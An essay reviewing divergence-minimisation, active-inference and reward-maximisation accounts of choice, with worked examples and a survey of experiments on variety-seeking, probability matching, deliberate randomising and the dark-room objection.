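*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies agents that maximise expected utility plus a term that depends on their choice probabilities. This term can favour randomising. If it is the entropy of those probabilities, the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(utility), a rule that economists call logit and psychologists call softmax. Under this rule, the ratio between the probabilities of any two options is the same on every menu that contains both.

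But an agent with no taste for variety can produce identical choices. If its utilities fluctuate from moment to moment with independent shocks from a Gumbel distribution, and it always takes the best option at that moment, its choice frequencies also follow the logit rule. A monkey that splits its choices 50–30–20 among three foods may want that mixture, or it may be maximising a reward that fluctuates. No number of choices among foods it is certain to receive would distinguish these explanations.

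Choices between gambles can distinguish the two accounts. Random-utility models, including the one with Gumbel shocks, satisfy *regularity*, which means that removing an option from the menu never makes the agent less likely to choose one that remains. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that agents who randomise deliberately in their model must sometimes violate regularity, because an agent may want to randomise between two options but choose neither without the other.

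A divergence minimiser can also choose an option less often after another option is removed. Suppose a monkey's target is 45% grape, 45% banana and 10% nut. It can choose a guaranteed grape, a guaranteed banana, or a closed box that holds a grape 40% of the time, a banana 40% and a nut 20%. It matches its target exactly by choosing the box half the time and each guaranteed fruit a quarter of the time. If the guaranteed banana is removed, the monkey can no longer use it to offset the extra grapes, and the best rate for choosing the guaranteed grape drops from 25% to about 11%. A reward maximiser whose reward values vary randomly between choices would choose the grape at least as often as before.

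### Does probability matching follow?

In a standard experiment, one option pays off 90% of the time and the other 10%. Always choosing the better option earns the most reward, but many people choose each option about as often as it pays off, a pattern called *probability matching*. Millidge and colleagues write that minimising a divergence results in "precisely this probability matching behaviour", and suggest that matching is therefore not purely irrational.

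We can check this. Let x be the fraction of choices that go to the better option. The probability of a reward is then

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

Suppose the person's target is to receive a reward 90% of the time. Always choosing the better option (x = 1) makes the chance of reward 90%, so the divergence is zero. Matching (x = 0.9) lowers the chance of reward to 82% and leaves a divergence of 0.029 nats. The divergence minimiser therefore always chooses the better option, as the reward maximiser does. It does the same for any target above 90%, because 90% is the highest chance of reward it can achieve.

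When two options pay 90% and 10% of the time, a divergence minimiser would match its choices to those odds if its target were a reward 82% of the time. With the same target, it should stop matching if the options instead pay 80% and 20%. Even the better option then falls short of 82%, so the agent should choose it every time. To match at these new odds, it would need a target of 68%. No fixed target for reward produces matching in general.

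Matching does follow if the target covers the choices themselves, say 90% left and 10% right. But this target only restates the behaviour unless something explains why preferences about left and right should match the chances of reward. The target probability of each choice could be proportional to exp(k × its chance of reward), which is the logit rule again. With k at about 2.75, the agent chooses the better option 90% of the time when the odds are 90–10, 84% at 80–20 and 75% at 70–30. The last two figures are slightly higher than matching predicts, so an experiment with several pairs of odds could distinguish the logit rule from matching.

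Millidge and colleagues add that matching may serve exploration, because someone who occasionally tries the poor option will notice if it improves. A reward maximiser who suspects that the odds could change has the same reason to try it, so matching in choice experiments does not automatically support divergence minimisation.

### Information and noise

Entropy is also where Millidge and colleagues find a reason to explore. Let o be what the agent observes and s a hidden fact that it does not know. The entropy of the observations always splits in two:

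H(o) = E[H(o | s)] + I(o; s)

The term E[H(o | s)] is noise, meaning the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden fact. I(o; s) is the *information gain*, the expected change in the agent's beliefs about the hidden fact after an observation. (The equation in the paper is missing a minus sign on its left-hand side, but the argument survives.) Substituting this into the divergence gives

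KL(p(o) ‖ τ(o)) = −E[ln τ(o)] − E[H(o | s)] − I(o; s)

Information gain enters the divergence with a minus sign, so an agent can lower its divergence by learning. Millidge and colleagues imagine a rat pulling a lever that unlocks one of two doors. On their account, the rat will check which door is unlocked even before it has any use for the answer. They conclude that information-seeking comes from divergence objectives, not evidence objectives.

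The equation supports a weaker conclusion. Noise also has a minus sign, so a nat of noise lowers the divergence as much as a nat of information does. Suppose an animal can watch one of three screens. Each screen shows one of two images, and the animal's target gives each image a probability of 50%. The hidden fact is whether a coin in a closed box lies heads up or tails up. The animal considers both equally likely, and knowing the answer will never bring it food.

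- The constant screen always shows the same image.
- The random screen picks an image by chance, whatever the coin shows.
- The revealing screen shows one image for heads and the other for tails.

Active inference provides a third objective. In one common form, expected free energy is −E[ln τ(o)] − I(o; s), so it counts information but not noise. Comparing this with the equation above shows that expected free energy equals the divergence plus the noise:

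G = KL(p(o) ‖ τ(o)) + E[H(o | s)]

| Screen | Noise | Information gain | Expected reward | Divergence | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Random | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Revealing | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |

A reward maximiser has no preference among the screens. A divergence minimiser avoids the constant screen but likes the random one as much as the revealing one. Only the active inference agent prefers the revealing screen to the other two. An animal that spent equal time at the random and revealing screens, and little at the constant one, would fit divergence minimisation best.

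The reward column also shows that an evidence maximiser is indifferent to information, because the expected reward is −0.693 for all three screens. Millidge and colleagues' claim that optimising the evidence objective effectively requires the agent to *minimise* information gain is therefore wrong. Entropy appears in their formula only because they have rewritten the objective in terms of the divergence, and the two entropy terms cancel.

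The predictions change once the animal has learned which side of the coin is up. If the coin stays as it is, the revealing screen shows the same image every time, and its divergence rises to 0.693. The divergence minimiser should now move to the random screen and stay there. The active inference agent has nothing more to learn from any screen, so its expected free energy is 0.693 for all three and it should become indifferent between them. Observing an animal after it has learned the answer may therefore be as useful as watching it learn. Exploration experiments have studied both information and novelty, but seldom with screens matched as closely as these.

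Divergence minimisation can favour information over noise if its target covers hidden facts as well as images. Hafner and colleagues propose such a joint target. The joint divergence is the divergence for the images plus the average divergence between the beliefs about the coin that each image justifies and the beliefs that the target associates with that image. If each image identifies the side of the coin with 99% probability under the target, the joint divergence is 2.31 nats for the constant screen, 1.61 for the random screen and 0.01 for the revealing screen. The preference for information comes from the link between images and coin that we put into the target.

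### What separates active inference from divergence minimisation

The formula for G helps to explain why Hafner and colleagues describe active inference as seeking the single most probable input, even though its formula for visible states already contains the entropy. The two descriptions differ in what is hidden. If the hidden state is the agent's own next situation, and its senses will show that situation without noise, expected free energy equals the divergence. If the only hidden facts are lasting features of the world, and the agent has learned them all, the information gain is zero and only −E[ln τ(o)] remains, which is the evidence objective with its sign reversed. Millidge and colleagues also expect active inference agents to reach this second case as they learn.

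Predictions also depend on whether the agent's preferences concern observations or hidden states. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* uses a formula with preferences over states. The formula adds "risk", the divergence of expected states from preferred states, to "ambiguity", the noise in observations. It then subtracts "novelty", the information the agent expects to gain about its model of the world, which tends to be larger for states it has rarely met. None of the three screens moves the coin, so if the agent's target is 50% heads, the risk is zero for every screen. Expected free energy is then 0 for the constant screen, 0.693 for the random one and 0 for the revealing one. This agent avoids the random screen but has no reason to prefer the revealing screen to the constant one, unless it treats the coin's position as part of its model. Two researchers could therefore both say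 they were testing active inference and expect different results from the same animal.

Predicted behaviour also depends on how the agent turns scores into actions. An active inference agent usually scores each plan separately and gives it a probability proportional to exp(−G), leaving aside a further term for how well the plan fits past observations. The monkey's target was 50% grape, 30% banana and 20% nut. For a plan that leads to one certain, visible food, G is just −ln τ, so the scores are 0.693, 1.204 and 1.609, and exp(−G) gives back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the monkey picks plans with these probabilities, it matches its target exactly, even though it never compared a varied diet with a monotonous one. But in the simulations in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, the agent adds up the probabilities of the plans that recommend each action and takes the action with the highest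 total, which would lead the monkey to eat a grape every morning.

Offering a coin flip between two fruits, alongside each fruit on its own, might distinguish an agent that minimises divergence overall from one that scores plans one at a time. The first would be indifferent between flipping the coin itself and letting the experimenter flip it, since the distribution of fruit is the same. The second would score the experimenter's coin better than either fruit alone. With a target of 50% grape and 50% banana, the coin scores zero and each fruit scores 0.693, where lower is better, so this agent should accept the coin half the time and take each certain fruit a quarter of the time.

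### Which way round the divergence goes

So far every divergence has averaged over the actual distribution. Statisticians call this the *reverse* KL divergence. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the target instead:

KL(τ ‖ p) = Σ τ(x) ln( τ(x) / p(x) )

The reverse divergence is large when the agent often meets outcomes that its target makes improbable, while the forward divergence is large when the agent rarely meets outcomes that its target makes probable. If the agent can match its target exactly, both are zero for the same behaviour, so the choice between them matters only when an exact match is impossible.

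Two fish with the same preferred distribution can choose differently if one minimises the reverse divergence and the other minimises the forward divergence. Suppose both have a target of 49% shallow water, 2% middle depths and 49% deep water, and each has to choose between two pools. In the first, currents would keep the fish in the shallows 98% of the time and at each of the other depths 1%. In the second, it would spend half its time at middle depths and a quarter each in shallow and deep water. The reverse divergence is 0.63 nats for the first pool and 1.27 for the second, so the fish that minimises it picks the first and spends only 1% of its time in deep water. The forward divergence is 1.58 nats for the first pool and 0.60 for the second, so the fish that minimises it picks the second and accepts spending half its time at the depths it likes least in order to visit both of its favourites.

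The forward direction has its own link to probability matching. In 1933 the statistician William Thompson considered how to test two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) describes his suggestion that if the evidence so far makes it 70% likely that one drug is better, 70% of the next patients should get that drug. Researchers now call this *Thompson sampling*.

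Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derived the rule from a divergence. They imagine an expert for each possible world, who knows that world and acts perfectly in it. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so it tries to stay close to whichever expert is the right one. Its cost is the forward divergence from the expert's behaviour to its own, averaged over the worlds. In the drug example, one expert always gives the first drug and the other always gives the second. If the agent gives the first drug with probability q, its average cost is

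−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, which is Thompson's rule. By contrast, if the experts never vary, the average reverse divergence is infinite whatever the agent does, because each drug is one that some expert would never give. If each expert gives the right drug 99% of the time, minimising the average reverse divergence makes the agent give the first drug 86% of the time instead of 70%. If the experts are right 99.9% of the time, the agent gives it 94% of the time.

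*A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) calls this way of selecting actions a probability matching method. But the agent matches the probability that an option is *best*, not how often it pays. In the task with payoffs of 90% and 10%, a Thompson sampler tries both options at first. After enough trials, it is almost sure which one is better and chooses that one almost every time. Ortega and Braun say that matching is clearly suboptimal for someone who knows the probabilities. Thompson sampling can therefore explain matching early in an experiment, but not matching that continues after hundreds of trials.

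Divergence minimisation also differs from maximising expected reward while the agent is still learning. Ortega and Braun simulated a gambling machine with ten levers that paid at different unknown rates. They compared their rule with Gittins indices, a method that works out in advance how much each lever is worth, including what the agent could learn by pulling it. Both eventually performed equally well, but the Gittins agent earned significantly more in the early trials.

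The gap is much larger in another of their examples, which has two buttons, A and B, and two equally likely worlds. In one world, the agent gets a reward only after pressing A a set number of times in a row, and a single press of B sends it back to the start. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. An agent that maximises expected reward commits to one button and knows which world it is in after one full run of presses. An agent that follows Ortega and Braun's rule draws a new guess about the world before every press. Until it happens to complete a full run of either button, it has no evidence about which world it is in, so it keeps pressing A and B at random. If the reward takes ten presses in a row, the reward-maximising agent needs about ten presses to identify the world, while the agent that keeps guessing needs about a thousand. Ortega and Braun suggest that the second agent could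 keep each guess for several presses, though they note that this can also fail if the required run keeps getting longer.

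## Choice experiments: variety, probability matching and deliberate randomising

### The snack experiment

A divergence minimiser with a broad target should prefer varied outcomes even when they are worth no more on average. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* derived this prediction from theory. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) then tested it on 20 students in Salzburg. The experimenters asked the students not to eat for at least three and a half hours beforehand so that they would care about the prizes, which were snacks.

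Each student rated 18 snacks, and the experimenters kept the six in the middle of the student's ranking, so no prize was a snack the student loved or hated. The student then made 300 choices between two lotteries, each containing one to four different snacks that were equally likely to be the prize. At the end, the experimenters picked one of these choices at random and played out the chosen lottery. In half of the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utility but different numbers of snacks.

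A lottery over n equally likely snacks has an entropy of ln n. If a student's target is spread evenly over the six snacks, the lottery's divergence from it is ln(6/n), which falls from 1.79 nats for one snack to 0.41 for four. A divergence minimiser with this target would therefore choose the lottery with more snacks, while an expected-utility maximiser would compare lotteries only by the average value of their snacks.

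The first analysis used regression to predict each student's choices from the differences in expected utility, risk (the variance of the utilities) and entropy. All 20 students preferred higher expected utility. Sixteen also leaned towards higher entropy, 14 of them significantly, while three significantly avoided it. Adding entropy improved the regression's score for 16 students, even after a penalty for the extra parameter, but these include the three who avoided entropy, whose choices count against the theory.

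Schwartenbeck and colleagues also fitted two versions of an active inference model, one that minimised the KL divergence and one without the entropy term. The KL version fitted 15 of the 20 students better. Its summed score was 276 points higher, but a single student accounted for 182 of those points. A comparison method that is less sensitive to outliers also favoured the KL version. These fits let each student have a different precision, which here controls how consistently someone picks the better-scoring option. But when all students shared the same precision, the two versions' summed scores were almost equal.

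The most direct test used trials in which the KL version gave one lottery at least a 70% chance of being chosen and the expected-utility version gave it at most 55%. The students who had such trials (all but two) chose that lottery 75% of the time. The test was not fully independent, because the experimenters had already fitted both models to the same choices. They had also estimated the students' preferences from those choices, although the estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the students' ratings.

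### Entropy or just more snacks?

The main weakness of the experiment is that entropy always rose with the number of snacks on the screen. Someone who likes larger sets would make the same choices, and so would someone who roughly adds up the appeal of the snacks in a lottery instead of averaging it. Chance decided which snack a student got, so a student who chose a lottery with four snacks could not pick among them later, although Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference as "keeping options open". In everyday life a larger menu usually lets people choose later, and the students may have carried over a habit of preferring one.

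Lotteries with unequal probabilities would separate these explanations. If one of four snacks has an 85% chance and the others 5% each, the entropy is 0.59 nats, less than the 0.69 of an even lottery over two snacks. With an even target distribution, a divergence minimiser would prefer the two-snack lottery, while someone who likes larger sets would prefer the four-snack one. The experiment had no lotteries like this.

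A second experiment replaced the snacks with colours. Nineteen students chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw a square in one of the colours from their chosen set. They tended to choose sets with more colours, although no colour earned them anything. This makes it less likely that the first result came from a quirk in how people value food. But the larger set still put more colours on the screen, so the confound remained. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility theory could include a bonus for entropy, but they argue that this would be an extra assumption, whereas their own theory requires the preference.

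The snack study seems to have no direct replication. Hartwig and Peters (2021), in *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization*, cite it in support of a theory of cooperation but do not repeat it.

The closest later test removed the larger set from the screen. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) had people choose between two similar buttons that each showed a picture when clicked. One button always showed the same picture, while the other drew from a library of 449. Neither button earned any reward. Within a few tens of trials, people chose the varied button about 80% of the time. The result was similar with spoken words.

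In another experiment, 148 people chose between picture libraries in 13 pairings, with each library holding between 1 and 64 pictures. They favoured a library of 8 over a library of 1 more strongly than a library of 64 over a library of 8, although the difference in entropy is 2.08 nats in both cases. People with an even target who knew both libraries should have favoured the larger one equally strongly each time. Seiler and colleagues explain the result by calculating entropy from the pictures each person had actually seen, since nobody can sample 64 pictures thoroughly in 100 trials. Measured this way, entropy predicted choices about equally well for both kinds of pairing.

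This is better evidence for a preference for entropy than the snack study, but it does not favour divergence minimisation over reward maximisation. Someone who enjoys a picture less each time it reappears would also switch to the varied button. Seiler and colleagues attribute the choices to boredom, which rose from 35% to 91% of the scale during the task in a pooled sample of 201 people. The larger library also gave people more pictures they had never seen, so they may have been seeking novelty.

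People also vary their actions more than reward alone would justify. Vidal, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, gave 40 people a budget of coins for sampling apricots before each of 10 or 20 bulk purchases. When most suppliers were good, the best policy was to spend the same amount before every purchase, but participants varied their spending. The researchers could explain this variation by adding three motives to their model: seeking information, avoiding risk and seeking entropy. This entropy is a property of the person's spending, not of the outcomes, so even a clear preference for it would not show that people match a target distribution of outcomes.

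### Probability matching

Psychologists have for decades studied another kind of variety, probability matching, in which people choose each option as often as it pays off. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* points out that when two buttons pay off 70% and 30% of the time, matching earns a reward on only 58% of trials (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), compared with 70% for always pressing the better button (maximising). According to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, people rarely maximise even though a typical task lasts hundreds or thousands of trials.

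How closely people match depends on the conditions. *Introducing a Method for Calculating the Allocation of Attention* compared 17 people who received payment and feedback with 15 who received neither. Late in training, the first group had moved past matching towards maximising. The second group fell short of matching, dividing their attention more evenly than the odds justified. In *A Re-examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) combined large payments, regular feedback and long training, and many participants ended up maximising.

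Other primates match less than people do. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* compared human adults and Guinea baboons on similar tasks. The adults matched only in the simplest version, which had two options, and came closer to maximising with three. The baboons maximised throughout. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that matching is a sign of a general biological drive to match distributions.

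It fits better with the theory that people match because they are looking for patterns. Someone who finds a rule behind the sequence could be right every time instead of 70% of the time. While they search, they have to predict the rarer outcome now and then, so their guesses come to resemble the sequence. With three options a pattern is harder to look for, and people give up and maximise. On this account, people who match are trying to maximise reward but have a false belief about how the outcomes arise.

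*Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* fitted a learning model to 84 people's choices. It estimated that about 85% of them searched for patterns, but that this reduced their performance by only about 6%. Continuing to explore reduced it by about 19%, and giving too much weight to recent outcomes reduced it by about 13%. All three habits are useful if the odds might change or the sequence might have structure.

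Evolution may also have favoured matching in some environments. Suppose birds can nest in a valley or on a hill, and each year the weather destroys every nest in one of the two places. The valley survives in 70% of years. If a lineage puts a fraction f of its nests in the valley, its long-run growth depends on

0.7 ln f + 0.3 ln(1 − f)

This expression is highest when f = 0.7, so a lineage that matches the weather's probabilities outgrows the others, while one that always nests in the valley dies out in the first bad year. Maximising the expression is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence from the weather's probabilities to the lineage's nesting probabilities. The weather sets the target here, so we don't have to infer it from the birds' behaviour. But if each nest's outcome were independent of the others, putting every nest in the valley would be best.

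Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize*, tested evolutionary models of this kind by paying people to guess which of two outcomes a lottery would produce. They found strong evidence of matching. The tendency to randomise differed between payoff environments as the models predicted, and it also varied with wealth and other personal characteristics. This partly supports the idea of an evolved tendency to match, but it does not show that people compared distributions as they chose.

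### People who randomise knowingly

Learning cannot explain variety when people know the odds and get no feedback. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between lotteries with stated prizes and chances. The experimenters asked some questions three times in a row and announced the repetition in advance, yet 71% of the students still changed their answer at least once. Only one decision from these rounds, picked at random, counted for payment, so students could not build up a varied collection of prizes.

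Almost all of this switching happened on what the experimenters called "hard" questions, where neither option was clearly better. In one, students chose between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery that paid 32, 45 or 56 tokens, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. Students thought about a hard question for a median of seven seconds the first time and two seconds on each repeat, so they probably decided on a mixture and then carried it out. Half of a separate group of 26 students still switched when the prizes were ten times larger.

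Students could sometimes also pay one token (five cents) to settle the choice between the lotteries with a simulated coin flip. Twenty-nine per cent did so at least once. Paying to randomise violates the independence axiom and also a weaker axiom, *betweenness*, under which a mixture of two lotteries ranks somewhere between them. Theories that replace expected utility but keep betweenness therefore do not explain it either.

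*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews several other cases of the habit, beyond small laboratory bets. When applicants to German universities had to submit several rankings, only one of which would be randomly chosen to count, 14% gave inconsistent rankings even though they had nothing to gain strategically. In laboratory experiments by the same researchers, 53% of people let a free coin flip decide for them.

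Some people randomise even when it costs them money. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had 84 students bet on a ball drawn from a cage. One bet paid $25 with a stated probability between 55% and 80%, and $5 otherwise. The other bet reversed these chances, so it was always worse. Each student chose 20 times on a single screen, and one of the 20 choices could count for payment. In at least one such question, 64% of the students mixed, meaning that they chose each bet no more than 17 times. Their expected payment was $17.14, compared with $18.35 for students who never mixed.

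The students who mixed came close to probability matching. They chose the better bet 11.6 times out of 20 when it paid off 55% of the time, and 15.5 times when it paid off 80% of the time. Mixing also seems to be a personal trait, since about half of the students mixed in all four kinds of task, including games against other players, and 17% never did. To check whether students were just trying to please the experimenters, Agranov and colleagues ran the task online and asked people, in bold red text, to choose the same bet all 20 times, but the request made no detectable difference.

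### Why they do it

*Satiation* explains why someone who buys 20 yoghurts picks several flavours, but not why someone varies 20 bets when only one will count. People may mistakenly carry the habit over and choose as if they would receive all 20 results. Agranov and colleagues tested this by revealing after each choice whether it was the one that counted, so students could consider every bet separately. The share who mixed in a worse bet fell from 64% to 41%, and was still only 45% when the same students went back to making 20 choices at once. Some mixing therefore looks like a mistake that people can learn to avoid. But the one-at-a-time procedure made no difference to mixing between a risky bet and a sure $15, where neither option is plainly worse.

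*Hedging* is the reason people most often give. About 70% of the deliberate switchers in Agranov and Ortoleva's first experiment mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. One theory supposes that a person is unsure how much they value different amounts of money, so they consider several possible utility functions and judge each lottery by whichever makes it look worst. They can then prefer a mixture to either lottery because it is not too bad under any of the functions. This explains why the students switched on hard questions, but such a person would never include the worse of the two $25 bets in a mixture, because it is worse under every utility function.

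People may also randomise out of indecision, when they cannot rank the options. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the switching and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain it. People switched more when salient features of the lotteries conflicted, for example when one lottery was better on the chance of an extreme outcome but worse on another feature. Indecision also explains the long pause before the first answer. But when an experimenter labelled the random option "I am not sure what to choose", people took it less than 10% of the time. Agranov and Ortoleva take this as a sign that the wording matters.

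*Regret* can account for mixing when one ball settles all 20 bets. Someone who always chooses the better bet then risks being wrong 20 times, and might accept a lower expected payment to avoid that. It cannot account for mixing when each bet has its own ball, because switching to the worse bet only makes an error on that bet more likely. The *gambler's fallacy* can account for mixing only when there are separate draws, since it involves believing that a high ball is "due" after a run of low ones. Agranov and colleagues ran both versions and found the same amount of mixing, so neither explanation can account for both results. The result with one ball also counts against pattern searching, since a single draw contains no sequence.

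### Predictions that hold for any target

Divergence minimisation predicted the direction of the snack result in advance, but not its size. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* allows the balance between utility and entropy to depend on context and prior beliefs, so a defender could have explained a failed prediction by saying that the students had narrow targets. Probability matching requires even more adjustment, because no fixed target for reward produces it in general. Predictions that hold whatever the target are therefore more informative.

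Suppose a student choosing between two $25 bets has a target of a 60% chance of winning. If the bets pay 80% and 20% of the time, the student reaches the target by choosing the better bet two-thirds of the time. If they pay 75% and 25% of the time, the student has to choose it 70% of the time. At 55% and 45%, the student gets closest to the target by choosing it every time. For any target of at least 50%, a divergence minimiser should choose the better bet at least as often when the two bets' odds are closer, but the students who mixed their choices chose it less often.

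Agranov and colleagues also checked this for each student. A student who aims for a 60% chance of $25 should aim for it again whenever the bets allow. Among students who mixed enough to be tested, 82% of the comparisons violated this rule. Most of these choices therefore can't be explained by a fixed target over prizes, or by any other stable preference over the final chances of winning.

Another prediction concerns the Allais paradox, a violation of expected utility. In one version, people choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $40, and then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so an expected-utility maximiser who takes the sure $30 should also take the 25% chance of $30. But many people take the sure $30 and then the 20% chance of $40.

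A divergence minimiser can never do this. Let d be the expected log target probability of the sure $30 minus that of the 80% gamble. The sure prize has no entropy and the gamble has 0.500 nats, so the agent takes the sure prize only if d is above 0.500. In the second pair, the difference shrinks to d/4, and the entropies are 0.562 for the 25% chance and 0.500 for the 20% chance. The agent takes the 20% chance only if d/4 + 0.062 is negative, which would require d to be below −0.25 as well as above 0.500. People who show the usual Allais pattern favour certainty, which a preference for entropy makes less attractive.

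Agranov and Ortoleva found that 25% of the students they tested violated expected utility on Allais-type questions. Students who switched answers on consecutive repeats were somewhat more likely to violate it, with a correlation of 0.22. The hedging theory predicts this link, because a sure prize is the only option whose value is the same under all of a person's utility functions. However, *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that testing expected utility on choices that vary requires a model of why they vary, so this evidence is not conclusive.

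The benefit of tossing a coin between two certain outcomes doesn't depend on the target, so it should be the same for gains and losses. Agranov and Ortoleva's review describes early results that conflict with this, in which the same people who like randomising over gains dislike it over losses. If these results hold up, they are hard to reconcile with divergence minimisation, whatever the target. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) offers a more general test, which checks whether someone's choices fit a preference for mixing across all lotteries. Divergence minimisation requires such a preference, but so do some rival theories.

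The experiment closest to a coin flip between two fruits offered people a choice between money and a mug. Only 6% chose to randomise, compared with about a third when the options were €7.50 for themselves alone or €5 each for themselves and someone else. A divergence minimiser prefers the coin to either sure prize unless its target makes one prize more than four times as probable as the other. Most of the other 94% seem more likely to have just taken the prize they wanted than to have had such unequal targets or to have randomised in their heads.

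### Can a broad target also avoid bad choices?

We can test whether one plausible target fits several findings, even without knowing someone's actual target. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva let people set the probability of receiving a sure amount instead of an even gamble between $20 and nothing. On average, people wanted to randomise when the sure amount was between $5.30 and $12. A broad target fits this well, because a divergence minimiser shifts gradually from the gamble to the sure amount as that amount rises.

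If the log of the target probability rises equally with every dollar, and any probability from 5% to 95% counts as mixing, the log must rise by about 0.88 per dollar to produce a range that wide. With that target, someone choosing between $4.90 and $5.15 would take the smaller amount about 45% of the time. Agranov and Ortoleva's first experiment offered this choice, with prizes of 98 and 103 tokens, and all 80 students took the larger amount every time. The two results come from different people, but a target steep enough to fit the students' choices would shrink the earlier range to only about 30 cents. A target that is almost flat except for a steep rise between $4.90 and $5.15 could fit both results, but the only reason to choose that shape would be to fit the data.

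The students' behaviour with the $25 bets is easier to fit if the target covers the choices themselves. In KL control, someone might have a default policy of choosing both bets equally often and depart from it when one pays better, which leads to the logit rule. If we tune that rule so that the better bet gets 77.5% of choices when the odds are 80–20, as it did among the students who mixed, it predicts 55% when the odds are 55–45. The actual figure was 58%. Agranov and colleagues similarly find that the choices between a risky bet and $15 roughly fit a theory that adds a preference for mixing to ordinary utility. They find the theory unsatisfying because its explanation for mixing is that people like to mix.

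This version predicts poorly when people choose only once. Agranov and colleagues asked 93 students to make each choice a single time, and 91% took the better bet at odds of 55–45, where the tuned rule predicts 55%. These students had already faced the same bets many times earlier in the experiment, and some had learned not to mix. Practice may therefore explain part of the gap, but a defender of this version would still need to explain why a default policy applies to 20 choices on a screen and not to one.

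## Exploration experiments: information, novelty, learnability and control

### The dark room objection

An empty, dark, soundproof room holds almost no surprises. If animals act to minimise surprise, as the free energy principle implies, it seems they should find such a room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what an animal expects as well as what it senses. Most animals have evolved to expect light, food and movement, so a dark room surprises them and they leave, while cave-dwelling species expect the dark and stay.

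Suppose a fox's target gives its den a probability of 10%, and a meadow, a wood and a stream 30% each. If surprise is the negative log of the target probability, we can compare three ways for the fox to spend its time:

| What the fox does | Average surprise | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays in the den | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Always stays in the meadow | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| Divides its time 10–30–30–30 | 1.314 | 0 |

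Friston's reply explains why the fox leaves the den, but a fox that minimises average surprise would then stay in the meadow for good. To explain why animals move around, Friston adds that their models describe a path through many states. If the fox considers a daily round of all four places more probable than a day in one place, it will travel to avoid surprise. A divergence minimiser with a broad target over places doesn't need expectations about whole days to move around, because staying in any one place, dark or light, matches that target poorly.

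Thornton, the information theorist, sees a dilemma in the claim that animals minimise surprise. The claim is true by definition if a theorist can give the animal any expectations, but if the animal has no expectations beyond the frequencies of its sensations, it ought to sit in the dark. Sun and Firestone make the same point in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), and add that hunger does not solve the problem, because someone lying in a dark room can predict that they will get hungrier. Friston could say that people also predict that they won't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone reply that this is either false or a formula that would explain any behaviour, like B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing.

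Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that animals hold some favourable predictions with high precision, so they change the world to fit these predictions instead of giving them up. Predictions about the body's needs may be innate, while others come from repeated actions or from parents and peers. In response, Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a nutrient drip and a thermostat. The room would meet every bodily expectation, yet few people would stay. They also point out that people often try to falsify their own predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch.

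The second objection, like Byrnes's example of the dentist's waiting room, does not affect KL control, because KL control's target is not a forecast. The Homeostatic Room is a problem only if the target covers only bodily states. If the target also covers sights, sounds and company, the room matches it badly. This reply works, but researchers need evidence that the target is broad other than the fact that people leave rooms.

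Another reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent minimising free energy over a long period should seek information now, even if that brings some surprise, because what it learns will help it predict better later. Sun and Firestone ask how long the period is. They doubt that better prediction explains why people replay a favourite song, or why a terminally ill patient finally takes an exciting trip.

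Animals seem to explore for reasons other than immediate bodily need. *Episodic curiosity for avoiding asteroids* (Holm, Wadenholt and Schrater, 2019) cites experiments in which rats deprived of food and water tended to explore a new environment before they ate or drank. Rats also explored when experimenters punished them with electric shocks for doing so. These results are evidence that rats want something from new places, which could be novelty, information or variety.

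### Setting novelty against surprise

These motives are easy to confuse. In the experiments below, *novelty* is the negative log of how often someone has encountered a state so far. *Surprise* is the negative log of the state's probability, given the previous state and the action just taken. Information gain is again a change in beliefs, here about which action leads to which state.

Suppose a button shows one of 50 pictures at random. Someone who has pressed it many thousands of times will still find each picture fairly novel, because each makes up only 2% of what they have seen. Each picture is also still surprising (about 3.9 nats), but the person has almost nothing left to learn. By contrast, a rarely visited street that you know how to reach is novel without being surprising.

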